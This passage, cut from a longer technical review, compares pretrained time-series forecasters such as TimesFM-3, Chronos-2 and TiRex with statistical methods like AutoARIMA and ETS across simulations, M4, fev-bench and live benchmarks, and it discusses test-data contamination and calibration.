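The model without a season has 3 quantities and a penalty of 7.2, compared with 90 for the seasonal model. With normal errors and 24 observations, the seasonal model is chosen over it only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by a factor of more than $e^{(90-7.2)/24}$, or about 31. With 48 observations, a factor of 2.2 is enough. In the study, automatic ETS chose a seasonal model for at least 98% of the 48-point series from each seasonal process.

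A correct model can therefore be impossible to estimate from the available data. Seasonal naive avoids this problem because it has no parameters to estimate. Ebrahim and colleagues also tested an ARIMA model that was given the true orders and estimated only the coefficients, and it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 ARIMA scenarios. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 points, choosing the orders automatically raised the error by 10% to 14%, so most of AutoARIMA's disadvantage on these short series came from model selection. For seasonal series with 24 points, even supplying the true orders was not enough, because estimation failed to converge for 156 of 200 series.

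Longer histories reversed the result. These are the MASE values for the seasonal ARIMA process:

| Method | 24 points | 48 points | 96 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.029 | 1.021 | 1.005 | 1.053 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.284 | 1.014 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Automatic ETS | 3.602 | 1.720 | 2.407 | 1.085 |
| Theta | 4.146 | 1.944 | 2.910 | 4.155 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.321 | 1.295 | 1.124 | 1.161 |

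With at least four cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Even seasonal naive beat TimesFM-3 at every length. On the seasonal ETS series, AutoARIMA's error was only 4% to 12% lower than TimesFM-3's. Theta's forecasts got worse as the series grew from 48 to 200 points because Theta estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, while the true pattern drifts.

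TimesFM-3 was at a disadvantage because it was not given the period. But when Ebrahim and colleagues supplied the month of the year as a covariate, encoded as a sine and a cosine wave, its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios.

### What the worst-case figure depends on

Ebrahim and colleagues chose the worst ratio as a summary after writing the protocol, so it was not one of the planned tests. Chance variation between series is a minor concern, since resampling the series gave a range for the worst ratio of 1.28 to 1.36 for TimesFM-3 and 2.07 to 2.38 for AutoARIMA. The ratio depends more on which processes and competitors were included.

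To vary the processes, they drew new parameters for every series and added outliers, more extreme noise, or both. TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the lowest worst ratio among the statistical methods was between 2.09 and 2.32. Outliers also weakened AutoARIMA on the seasonal ARIMA series, where it now led at only two of the three lengths with at least four cycles, by 15% and 5%.

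Much of the remaining gap comes from measuring every method against a seasonal naive forecast that uses the true period. In another version, the statistical methods used a period of 12 only if a test detected seasonality, and the test required at least three cycles. AutoARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, almost the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, but its MASE on the 24-point seasonal ARIMA series was still 2.30. The ratio fell because seasonal naive no longer used the true period on those series, and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. TimesFM-3 was then the best method with 1.45, so AutoARIMA's ratio was 2.30/1.45 instead of 2.30/1.09.

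An analyst who knows the period can also avoid AutoARIMA's worst failures. Seasonal naive was the best method in both scenarios with two seasonal cycles, so using it there and AutoARIMA everywhere else would have given a worst ratio of 1.62. This rule benefits from hindsight, but a simple precaution like it could have removed most of the gap in this design.

A software failure inflated the ETS result on the 96-point seasonal ARIMA series. The Python program for automatic ETS scored 2.41, while R's version scored 1.04 on the same data. The Python program had set the seasonal smoothing parameter near zero, which kept the seasonal pattern almost fixed. With R's result, the worst ratio for ETS outside the two-cycle scenarios falls from 2.72 to 2.13. The average of three methods includes the faulty ETS forecasts and had its worst ratio, 2.08, in the same scenario, so 2.08 is probably too high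 as well.

The result also does not extend to pretrained forecasters in general. Four others had much larger worst ratios: 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. The first three were within 2% to 4% of the best method in the median scenario, so one could not have predicted these failures from their typical accuracy.

### Series with many zeros

For products that sell in only 30% of periods, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose statistical method. But forecasting zero every time gave an even lower MASE at every length. TimesFM-3 scored well only because its point forecast, the median, is close to zero for such products.

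TimesFM-3's median forecast had a higher RMSSE than AutoARIMA's forecast at every length. RMSSE favors forecasts of the mean, and the average of the model's nine quantiles estimates the mean better than the median does. By RMSSE, that average was about as accurate as the average of the product's past sales.

The quantile forecasts had a similar weakness. TimesFM-3's quantile loss was about 15% lower than that of the general-purpose statistical methods, whose normal distributions allow negative sales, but quantiles read directly from the past data did 2% to 3% better still. Results for the other four pretrained forecasters were much the same. However, sales in this process were independent from one period to the next, which is the best case for a method that ignores the order of past sales. The result might not hold for a product whose demand is growing or seasonal.

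### Interval coverage

TimesFM-3's 80% intervals averaged 80% to 83% coverage at each series length. The statistical methods' intervals were too narrow with 24 points but had at least 80% coverage with 96 or more. These averages combine scenarios with coverage above and below 80%. TimesFM-3's coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%, and its typical deviation from 80% was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for AutoARIMA.

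The difference was clearest on the series with a sudden jump. The statistical methods treated the jump as evidence of high noise and produced intervals so wide that they contained 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%.

### Forecasts up to 48 steps ahead

TimesFM-3's robustness did not last at longer horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated the processes again with 48 points to forecast and ran TimesFM-3, TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2 and the statistical methods. For steps 25 to 48, TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for AutoARIMA, but TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median scenario.

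These ratios exclude the S-shaped growth process, on which all three pretrained forecasters failed badly. With 200 points of history, the series had already levelled off near 200 before the forecast began, and it stayed there:

| Method | Average forecast at step 48 | MASE over 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| AutoARIMA | – | 2.51 |
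| Repeating the last value | – | 1.11 |

The study does not establish why the networks forecast a decline. A user can catch this kind of failure by comparing a long-range forecast with the latest level of the series.

### M4 and recent economic series

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, so Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the methods on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, all with at least 120 months of history. On M4's overall score, where Naive 2 scores 1 and lower is better, TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, level with the entries ranked fifth to seventh in M4 but behind the top four, which scored 0.831 to 0.849. TiRex scored 0.855, Chronos-2 0.860, the average of three statistical methods 0.868 and AutoARIMA 0.891. Many of these differences are too small to establish a ranking. Contamination is possible here too, although TimesFM-3's documented real training data exclude M4's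 monthly series.

The team then repeated the test using only the most recent part of each history. The MASE values were:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Average of three methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

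On the M4 series, as in the simulations, TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA was largest with two years of data. It was 11%, compared with 42% on the simulated seasonal ARIMA series, probably because many real series are less strongly seasonal. Switching to seasonal naive for short histories would have made the M4 forecasts worse, although it worked in the simulations. Averaging the three statistical methods worked well on M4 despite doing poorly in the simulations.

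The simulations are a weak guide to individual real series. About 76% of the M4 series resembled at least one simulated series with random parameters, judged by features such as the strength of trend and seasonality. Ebrahim and colleagues used the ten most similar simulated series to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with AutoARIMA on each M4 series. The correlation between the predicted and actual results was only 0.06.

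A further test used 101 monthly US economic series. Each method received the 20 years up to December 2024 and forecast January 2025 to June 2026, a period later than TimesFM-3's documented training data. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. The medians were much closer, at 0.411 and 0.426, because a few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much too far. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than seasonal naive but not significantly different from any other statistical method. All the forecasts covered the same 18 months, so unusual economic conditions in that period could have affected many of the series.

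### Computing time and licences

The team timed the methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 points. The statistical programs each used one processor core:

| Method | Milliseconds per series |
|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.8 |
| Theta | 9.1 |
| TimesFM-3, on a consumer graphics card | 24.9 |
| TimesFM-3, on an ordinary processor with 12 threads | 47.1 |
| Automatic ETS | 106.7 |
| AutoARIMA | 2,369.7 |

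At these speeds, AutoARIMA would take more than three hours to forecast the retail chain's 5,000 products on one core, or about nine minutes if it could divide the work evenly among 22 cores. TimesFM-3 would take about two minutes on the graphics card and four on the processor. The user doesn't have to train TimesFM-3, so the usual objection that neural forecasters are slow does not apply here.

TimesFM-3's weights have a non-commercial licence, which is a bigger obstacle for a company. TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt allow commercial use, but none was as robust as TimesFM-3 in the simulations.

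## Public benchmarks and contaminated test data

Developers usually compare pretrained forecasters on public collections of real series. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, cite a study in which 46% of the methods compared could be made to look best by choosing four favorable test datasets. Larger benchmarks make such selection harder, but their data are also public, so a network may have trained on them.

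### How fev-bench scores a model

Shchur and colleagues drew fev-bench's 100 tasks from 96 datasets, 66 of which come from energy, cloud computing and retail. Forty-six tasks use hourly or more frequent data, 20 use daily data and 17 use weekly data. Only 17 use monthly, quarterly or yearly data, which made up 95% of the series in the M4 competition.

The benchmark summarises each model's errors in two ways. The win rate is the chance that the model beats a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task. It ignores the size of each win, and it changes when new competitors join. The skill score compares the model's error on each task, $E_r$, with that of the seasonal naive forecast, $B_r$, and takes a geometric mean over the $R$ tasks:

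$$S=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

If a model's error is half the seasonal naive error on one task and double it on another, its skill score is zero, because 0.5 × 2 = 1.

A model's lead might depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. To check this, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and compare the models again. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Chronos-2's lead over every other model in the original comparison passed this test, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to separate. The ranges are probably too narrow because the method treats tasks as independent, even though 15 tasks come from one collection of computer-monitoring data and several datasets appear at three or four frequencies.

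### Scores and running times

These are some of the results. The statistical ensemble is Petropoulos and Svetunkov's combination of four models, which came sixth in M4.

| Model | Skill, quantile loss | Skill, MASE | Win rate, quantile loss | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% | 91.4% | 0.8 |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 30.0% | 83.3% | 0.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 30.2% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
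| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9% | 26.5% | 67.0% | 0.3 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 32.2% | 20.5% | 51.4% | 828.8 |
| AutoARIMA | 21.3% | 11.6% | 41.4% | 20.1 |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 16.4% | 45.5% | 146.9 |
| Automatic ETS | −26.8% | 2.3% | 33.0% | 3.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% | 19.6% | 0.5 |

The skill scores imply that Chronos-2's quantile loss was 34% lower than the statistical ensemble's and its MASE 23% lower, so part of its advantage comes from better estimates of uncertainty. Automatic ETS was even weaker than the ensemble at estimating uncertainty. Its point forecasts were slightly better than those of seasonal naive, but its quantile forecasts were much worse.

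The times are medians and include any training. The pretrained forecasters ran on a graphics card and the statistical models on 16 processor cores, so the times reflect differences in hardware as well as method. But the difference between Chronos-2 and the ensemble, a factor of about 180, is hard to explain by hardware alone.

Seven of fev-bench's eight authors also helped build Chronos-2, which is a reason for caution, although the data, code and detailed results are public. Chronos-2 has since lost its lead among pretrained forecasters. Jain and Sen, also reporting on their own organization's model, say that TimesFM-3 ranks first among them on fev-bench, GIFT-Eval and TIME for both point and quantile forecasts.

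GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 55 datasets. It comes with a separate training collection of about 230 billion observations, so developers can train a network without using the test data. TIME has 50 tasks from datasets that earlier benchmarks had not used, with a larger share from nature and economics. Neither benchmark includes covariates.

The statistical ensemble exceeded fev-bench's six-hour time limit on four tasks, so Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive score on those tasks. This rule had little effect on the result. If the ensemble had done as well on those four tasks as on the other 96, its skill score on quantile loss would have been 21.5%. If it had matched Chronos-2's average on them, the score would still have been only 22.7%.

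### Why the gap is wider than on monthly series

TimesFM-3 and an average of three statistical methods had the same MASE on the long monthly M4 series in Ebrahim and colleagues' test. The much wider gap on fev-bench has several possible explanations, and Shchur and colleagues' results can partly test some of them.

Frequency is one. The paper gives no separate scores for monthly or hourly tasks, but it recalculates the averages with equal weight for each of six frequency groups, and again with equal weight for each of seven domains. The last column follows from the two skill scores:

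| Weighting | Chronos-2 skill | Ensemble skill | Chronos-2's quantile loss relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each task | 47.3% | 20.7% | 34% lower |
| Equal for each domain | 45.3% | 21.5% | 30% lower |
| Equal for each frequency group | 44.1% | 23.2% | 27% lower |

Weighting the frequencies equally raises the share of monthly, quarterly and yearly tasks from 17% to 33%, and the gap shrinks. This suggests that pretrained forecasters have a larger advantage on high-frequency data, but the reason is unclear because the frequency groups also differ in subject, length of history and covariates.

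Covariates, which Chronos-2 used and the ensemble did not, explain a small part of the gap. Without the gain they brought on 42 of the 100 tasks, Chronos-2's overall skill score would be about 44.8%, and its lead over the ensemble would fall from 34% to 30%. TiRex used no covariates and forecast every series separately, yet its quantile loss was 28% lower than the ensemble's.

The limits on the statistical models may matter more. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave these models only the last 1,000 observations and capped seasonal periods at 200 steps. In one-minute data, 1,000 observations cover less than 17 hours. In five-minute data, a day has 288 steps, which is over the cap. The ensemble therefore could not model a daily cycle on the 13 tasks with such data. Chronos-2 could use 8,192 observations. Input length alone doesn't explain the results, since TiRex came second with 2,048,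 but the paper doesn't test how much the limits reduced the statistical models' accuracy.

Multiple seasonal cycles may also help explain why neural networks outperform the statistical ensemble. Hourly electricity use has daily and weekly cycles. Each of the ensemble's component models allows only one cycle, while a network can learn both from its training data. Testing this conjecture would require a statistical model that handles several cycles, such as a regression with Fourier terms and ARIMA errors, and fev-bench's published comparison doesn't include one.

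### Direct and indirect contamination

Pretrained forecasters could also do well on public data because their training data contained information about the test values. Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct contamination, where the test series itself is in the training data, from indirect contamination, where the training data contain related series from the test period. For example, training on German share prices from early 2020 exposes a network to the shape of the pandemic crash, which could help it "forecast" American share prices for the same weeks.

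One study traced the data behind 22 published models and identified 401 datasets. Only about 24 of these (6%) were absent from the pretraining and fine-tuning data of every model. A dataset was ruled out if it was in even one model's training data, so an individual model may not have been trained on all of the other 94%. A fair comparison of two particular models can therefore draw on more datasets than a fair comparison of all 22, which is limited to those 24 or so.

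Dataset names do not reliably show whether collections overlap. The same electricity readings are called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Another dataset is a subset of Australian electricity demand with every value divided by 1,000. Conversely, two collections contain a dataset of car rides with the same name and cited source, but one has Uber's rides and the other has Lyft's.

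fev-bench relies on developers to report overlaps. TimesFM-2.5's training data overlapped with 10% of the tasks and Moirai-2.0's with 28%, while Chronos-2's developers reported no overlap. Shchur and colleagues replace a model's score on each affected task with that of Chronos-Bolt. They also tried dropping the ten tasks that overlapped with the training data of any model except Moirai-2.0, which they left out of this check. The ranking stayed the same, with skill scores of 47.0% for Chronos-2 and 20.1% for the ensemble. This is reassuring about reported direct contamination, but it can't detect unreported overlaps or indirect contamination.

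### Experiments with large effects

Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. The model forecast metro ridership in 2024, which was not in its training data. One version was trained on bus, road and train ridership up to the start of the test period, and the other on the same series up to the end of that period. The mean absolute error was 439 for the first and 248 for the second, a reduction of 43%. Nearly all the training series moved closely with metro ridership, which made the conditions ideal for contamination.

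Meyer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which related series made up only a small part of the training data. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and used it to forecast the American S&P 500 index in 2020. Extending the training data for the seven indices from the end of 2019 to the end of 2020 lowered the average forecast error up to 1 May from 217 to 190, or by 12%. The model trained on the extended data was more accurate in eight of ten training runs. After 1 May, the two versions were equally accurate, as one would expect if the advantage came from training on data that included the crash. But all ten runs forecast the same event, so they are weak evidence of the effect's usual size.

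Aksu and colleagues, the developers of GIFT-Eval, examined direct contamination by comparing two versions of the pretrained forecaster Moirai, one trained on data that overlapped with the benchmark and one trained without the overlap. On five-minute traffic data from Seattle at a medium horizon, the large model's average percentage error was 33% with the overlap and 85% without it. The small model's error was 75% with the overlap and 77% without it. On taxi data from Shenzhen, the version with the overlap did worse in four of nine comparisons. The two versions were trained on different collections of data, so the overlap may not be the only cause of the differences in error.

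### Rain gauges in Chronos's training data

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured direct contamination in models that people use. The training files of the original Chronos models include daily rainfall from some American gauges but not from others in the same network. Yang and colleagues matched 299 test histories from the included gauges to the training files, value by value. They compared these with 300 histories from the other gauges for the same years, 2010 to 2014. Each history had 512 days of input and 64 days to forecast.

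MASE was useless here, as with mostly-zero sales, because about 73% of days were dry. Yang and colleagues instead used cross-entropy, Chronos's training loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual values a higher probability.

If contamination had helped, the loss would have been lower on the included gauges, but for the model with 46 million parameters it was 3.7% higher. Five models from other families, whose published training data don't list any of these gauges, also had higher losses on the included gauges, so the rainfall probably explains the difference. After an adjustment for the amount of rain to forecast, the Chronos loss was 2.3% higher on the included gauges, with a 95% interval from 4.8% lower to 9.6% higher.

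The favourable end of that interval is the largest advantage consistent with the data. Across four Chronos models and two ways of calculating the interval, it ranged from 4.8% to 5.7%. In a separate comparison with the five other models, it was 5.8%. The upper limit is therefore about 5% to 6%, and the best estimate is no advantage. This limit applies to cross-entropy, which can't be converted directly into forecast error. For the 46-million-parameter model, an advantage at the limit would mean that the model gave the actual values about 10% more probability on average. The study was fairly small and would have reliably detected only a true advantage of 11.5% or more.

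Yang and colleagues then tested how many times a network must be trained on a series before it memorizes it. They continued training six models on data in which they had planted copies of certain rainfall histories. Exact copies gave a detectable advantage after 8 to 10 exposures for the largest Chronos model and for TimesFM, after 20 for a smaller Chronos model, and after 80 for Lag-Llama. The small Moirai model showed no detectable advantage after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of a gauge's record about once, and almost never included a complete test history as a single example.

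### Why both sets of results can hold

The rainfall study does not measure the indirect contamination that helped in Madrid, because both groups of gauges benefited from nearby gauges in the training data that recorded the same storms. Gauges outside the training data had a median correlation of 0.63 with the most similar of their nearest neighbours inside it. The limit of 5% to 6% applies only to the extra benefit of training on a gauge's own record.

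The models also differ in how much they could memorize. The small transformer in the stock-market experiment was trained on its few hundred series up to 20 times, whereas Chronos was trained on each rainfall record about once, among a vast number of others. The Moirai results also fit this explanation, because its published training schedule implies several passes over the data. The small Moirai gained little from the overlap and was also the one that failed to memorize planted copies. Yang and colleagues couldn't train the large Moirai stably, so they have no comparable result for the version that gained most.

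The results for Chronos may not apply to other model families. TimesFM was the only family that clearly responded to planted near-copies and to mixtures of a test history with another series, so indirect contamination could affect it more.

Neither set of results therefore gives a percentage to subtract from a benchmark score. A user can't assume that a model's lead comes from contamination, or that contamination is negligible elsewhere because it was small for rainfall. Comparing a model's accuracy on old and new data is also not enough, because the data can change. In the rainfall study, rainfall changed after June 2024, which made the later period easier to forecast than the earlier one by about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges.

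Meyer and colleagues conclude that every test observation should come after the training data of every model in the comparison. Shchur and colleagues accept that this prevents test data from leaking into training, but consider it unsuited to developing models because developers would have to wait months for each result.

### Calibration on real data

Quantile loss rewards both accurate point forecasts and well-calibrated probabilities, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities are right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration separately. For each of the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, they compared the level with the share of outcomes below the forecast quantile, then averaged the gaps. If 84% of outcomes fall below the 0.9 quantile, for example, the gap at that level is 0.06.

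One study tested five pretrained forecasters, ARIMA and N-BEATS on six datasets: product reviews, M5 sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. The pretrained forecasters had average calibration gaps close to or below 0.05 on every dataset except patents, where all the methods did badly and were overconfident. The pretrained forecasters were better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS, whose intervals were consistently too wide on the other five datasets.

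The ARIMA result needs some caution, because the study may have fitted the model or produced its intervals poorly. Adler and colleagues also simulated pure noise and a series in which each value depends on the previous one. ARIMA describes both processes exactly, so with enough data a correctly fitted model should have nearly perfect intervals on them. Its point forecasts were good, but its intervals were still worse than those of the pretrained forecasters.

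Calibration got worse when a network fed its own forecasts back in as inputs to reach a distant horizon. All the models that did so were overconfident, especially those that forecast only 16 or 32 steps at a time. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast a long horizon without this feedback, tended to be better calibrated.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies stricter tests to 14 pretrained forecasters on 55 GIFT-Eval datasets. Averaged over all steps of the horizon, most models had gaps of 0.05 to 0.075, close to Adler and colleagues' figures. But averaging can cancel out errors when intervals are too narrow for tomorrow and too wide for next week. The gaps were about 40% larger when measured separately for each step. The 80% intervals from one model, Sundial, contained only 40% of outcomes.

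Errors in high and low forecasts can also cancel each other out. When a small Moirai model forecast pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, compared with the expected 10%. A shop's forecast intervals could likewise be right on average but wrong in the busiest weeks.

A user can correct some of this without retraining the network. If only 84% of past outcomes fell below the 0.9 quantile, the user can use a higher quantile instead. Fitting such a correction on the earliest 20% of forecasts reduced the average gap on later ones by 37%. On daily traffic data from Seattle, it raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. The same correction applies to every forecast, so it can't fix intervals that are too narrow for high forecasts and too wide for low ones.

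### Financial data

Results on a general benchmark may be a poor guide to performance in a specialised field. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (Bejarano, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Office of Financial Research (OFR), compared about a dozen methods on data covering shares, bonds, currencies, commodities, options and indicators of banks' condition. The methods include ARIMA, Theta, N-BEATS and a linear network, all without covariates.

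Researchers usually make their own choices about which securities to include and how to treat stale prices. OFR's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) explains that these choices can change a study's conclusions, so a new method may appear better because of how its developers prepared the data. The paper cleans each dataset according to an established paper on that market and gives every method the same cleaned data.

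No family of methods could forecast asset returns to any useful degree. This is expected in an active market, because traders who spot a predictable rise buy early, which removes it. Machine-learning and hybrid methods forecast better on bank indicators and on basis spreads, which are gaps between the prices of closely related assets, such as a Treasury bond and its futures contract. Even within finance, the value of a more flexible method depended on whether the series had a pattern to find.

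### Hyndman's criteria

Hyndman accepts that pretrained forecasters have changed how organisations produce forecasts, because a team can now forecast new data without building a model for each series. He does not think they have yet been shown to be more accurate in general. He proposes judging such claims by the quality of the statistical model they are compared against, by rolling-origin tests on the organisation's own data, and by total cost.

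On the first criterion, Hyndman cites a 2024 review by Bergmeir, which found that papers on pretrained forecasters often leave out statistical methods or implement them poorly. A fair test would let the statistical side combine models, as the best M4 entries did. fev-bench includes a strong statistical combination, but its limits on history and seasonal period are a weakness. In Adler and colleagues' study, the only statistical competitor was an ARIMA model with questionable intervals.

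The second criterion, testing on a company's own data, addresses two weaknesses of leaderboards. An average over 100 tasks can hide poor results on the kind of series the company needs to forecast, and public test series are much more likely than private ones to be in a network's training data. Private series may still share shocks such as the pandemic with the training series, so the test period should be recent.

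Choosing a forecasting method means weighing computing time, hosting, delays, dependence on a supplier and the difficulty of explaining forecasts. Hyndman describes ETS, ARIMA, Theta and simple combinations of them as cheap and fast. fev-bench's timings support this for ETS, which took 3.5 seconds per 100 series, but not for the four-model ensemble, which took 147 seconds. For a company with a graphics card, the pretrained forecaster may be cheaper to run, and the case for the statistical model then depends on the other factors.

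## Forecasts of data recorded after training

Data recorded after a network's training ended cannot have been in its training collection, so researchers use such data to test forecasts in two ways. In a live test, every forecaster submits its forecast before the outcome occurs. In a later test, a researcher runs a network with fixed weights on data recorded since its release, as Ebrahim and colleagues did with 101 economic series.

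### Live tests and later tests

Both designs rule out direct and indirect contamination, though a later test does so only if the weights are unchanged. Users can check whether the weights of a downloaded network have changed, but they can't check this for an online service that its developer may update.

A live test also prevents researchers from making choices with knowledge of the outcome. In a retrospective test, a researcher could try several networks, input lengths and start dates, then publish the combination with the best results. Registering the plan in advance reduces this risk. A retrospective test may also use revised figures that nobody had at the time, because statistical offices often correct data after first publishing them.

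The main drawback of a live test is that nobody can score a forecast until the period it covers has passed. A 12-month forecast takes a year to score, so live platforms mostly forecast hours or days ahead. They also need sources that publish quickly and automatically, so they tend to use data from power grids, weather stations and websites rather than shop sales. A later test of a two-year-old network can use two years of data from any series, including a retailer's private ones, and takes only as long as the computer needs to run it. If the network was released last month, however, only a month of data is available.

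### Activity on GitHub

Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, describe a live benchmark built on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counts four kinds of activity, such as code uploads and new stars (users' bookmarks), in the 400 projects with the most stars. The series are hourly, daily, weekly and monthly. The table gives each method's median error divided by the error of always forecasting zero, and its average rank among 11 methods:

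| Method | MASE, relative to zero forecast | Quantile loss, relative to zero forecast | Rank on MASE | Rank on quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| TiRex | 0.76 | 2.27 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.79 | 2.34 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.27 | 2.95 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Theta | 1.52 | 2.49 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Automatic ETS | 2.80 | 2.23 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
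| AutoARIMA | 3.16 | 2.26 | 7.8 | 5.8 |

TimesFM-2.5's median MASE was 52% lower than seasonal naive's and about 80% lower than those of ETS and AutoARIMA. But the statistical methods all did worse than a constant forecast of zero, which suggests that many of these series are zero in most periods. On such series MASE favours the pretrained forecasters' median forecasts, so part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. ETS and AutoARIMA had about the same median quantile loss as three of the four pretrained forecasters, but worse average ranks. No method beat the zero forecast on quantile loss, probably because that forecast is exactly right whenever the series is zero.

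These results cover too little time to judge how stable the ranking is. They end on 12 February 2026, and the hourly forecasts began only on 8 February. Garza and colleagues expect the ranking to shift. Some forecasts for early dates may also have been made after those dates, since the first monthly forecast date, 1 October 2025, was before Chronos-2's release.

### Electricity grids

*TS-Arena* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), from the same Paderborn group as *Rethinking Evaluation*, describes the group's live forecasting platform. The platform started with 186 series of electricity prices, generation and consumption from Germany, Finland and the United States. Each day it opens rounds in 14 challenges and gives participants the last 1,000 observations of each series. It accepts forecasts only until the next observation is due, 15 minutes or an hour later. Participants forecast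 one day ahead in 15-minute steps or three days ahead in hourly steps.

The published results, however, come from a later test, in which the group ran the networks retrospectively on 2025, entering each one from its release date, for a total of more than 5,000 rounds. The only statistical methods included were seasonal naive and two kinds of average, so the results don't show how the networks compare with ARIMA or ETS. The largest version of Chronos-Bolt, which was included for almost the whole year, had a MASE of 0.723, 26% below seasonal naive's 0.975. Most of the other pretrained forecasters also beat seasonal naive, but both versions of VisionTS++, which adapts a network designed for images, did worse.

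The platform ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess, based on which of two methods had the lower error in each round they shared. Chronos-2 led with 1,289, ahead of TiRex with 1,270 and Moirai-2.0 with 1,263, while seasonal naive had 922. The top three are too close to separate, since their uncertainty ranges extend roughly 70 to 100 points on each side. These ranges come from replaying the same rounds in random order, so they measure only how much the ratings depend on that order. The ranking could change more in a different year. *TS-Arena* gives only the ranking at the end of 2025, not how it changed over time. The platform now ranks a model only after four weeks of results, to avoid rewarding a lucky start.

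### Ten public data streams

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 public datasets and reports results for the 10 whose data arrived reliably in June 2026. Most of these are single series, such as the bitcoin price, the flow of the Potomac River, air pollution in Shanghai and daily views of one Wikipedia article. The paper calls the benchmark live, but it describes software that creates a forecasting task once enough new observations have arrived to score it, so models would be forecasting outcomes that had already been recorded.

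The most striking claim from live testing is that it reverses the usual ranking. On quantile loss, Moirai-2.0 came first, while Chronos-2, the leader on three fixed benchmarks, fell behind most other pretrained forecasters. The detailed results make this hard to believe. For bitcoin, Chronos-2 had a lower root mean squared error than Moirai-2.0 (484 against 569) but a quantile loss 14 times as high. For temperatures at San Francisco airport, the standard deviation of the squared errors was 26 to 27 for seven methods, including Chronos-2 and all the statistical ones, but only 0.7 to 3.9 for the other five, including Moirai-2.0. The benchmark therefore probably scored the two groups on different dates, and perhaps calculated their quantile loss differently.

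An appendix supports this explanation. In it, Wen and colleagues compare each pair of methods only on forecasts that both made. Chronos-2 ranks first on quantile loss, followed by TiRex and Moirai-2.0, which is close to the order on the fixed benchmarks.

TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Chronos-2 seem to share their test dates with the statistical methods, so those comparisons are safer. The geometric mean of TimesFM-2.5's root mean squared error over the ten datasets was 43% lower than that of seasonal naive, 40% lower than ARIMA's and 50% lower than ETS's. Toto-1.0, also a pretrained forecaster, did worse than all four statistical methods on this measure.

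The statistical methods were also poorly set up. The benchmark fixes settings such as the ARIMA orders in advance instead of choosing them for each series. On one Shanghai temperature series, ETS had an error of 7.7 degrees, compared with 1.4 for seasonal naive. For the tidal water level at San Francisco, ARIMA, ETS and seasonal naive had errors of 0.73 to 0.87. In a one-day sample, the level had a standard deviation of only 0.56, so always forecasting the average might have beaten all three. TimesFM-2.5 would therefore probably lead well-fitted models by less than the 40% and 50% margins.

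Over four consecutive weeks, the lead on quantile loss shifted among the pretrained forecasters Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. With so few series, chance alone could cause such changes.

### Carbon intensity in Norway and Sweden

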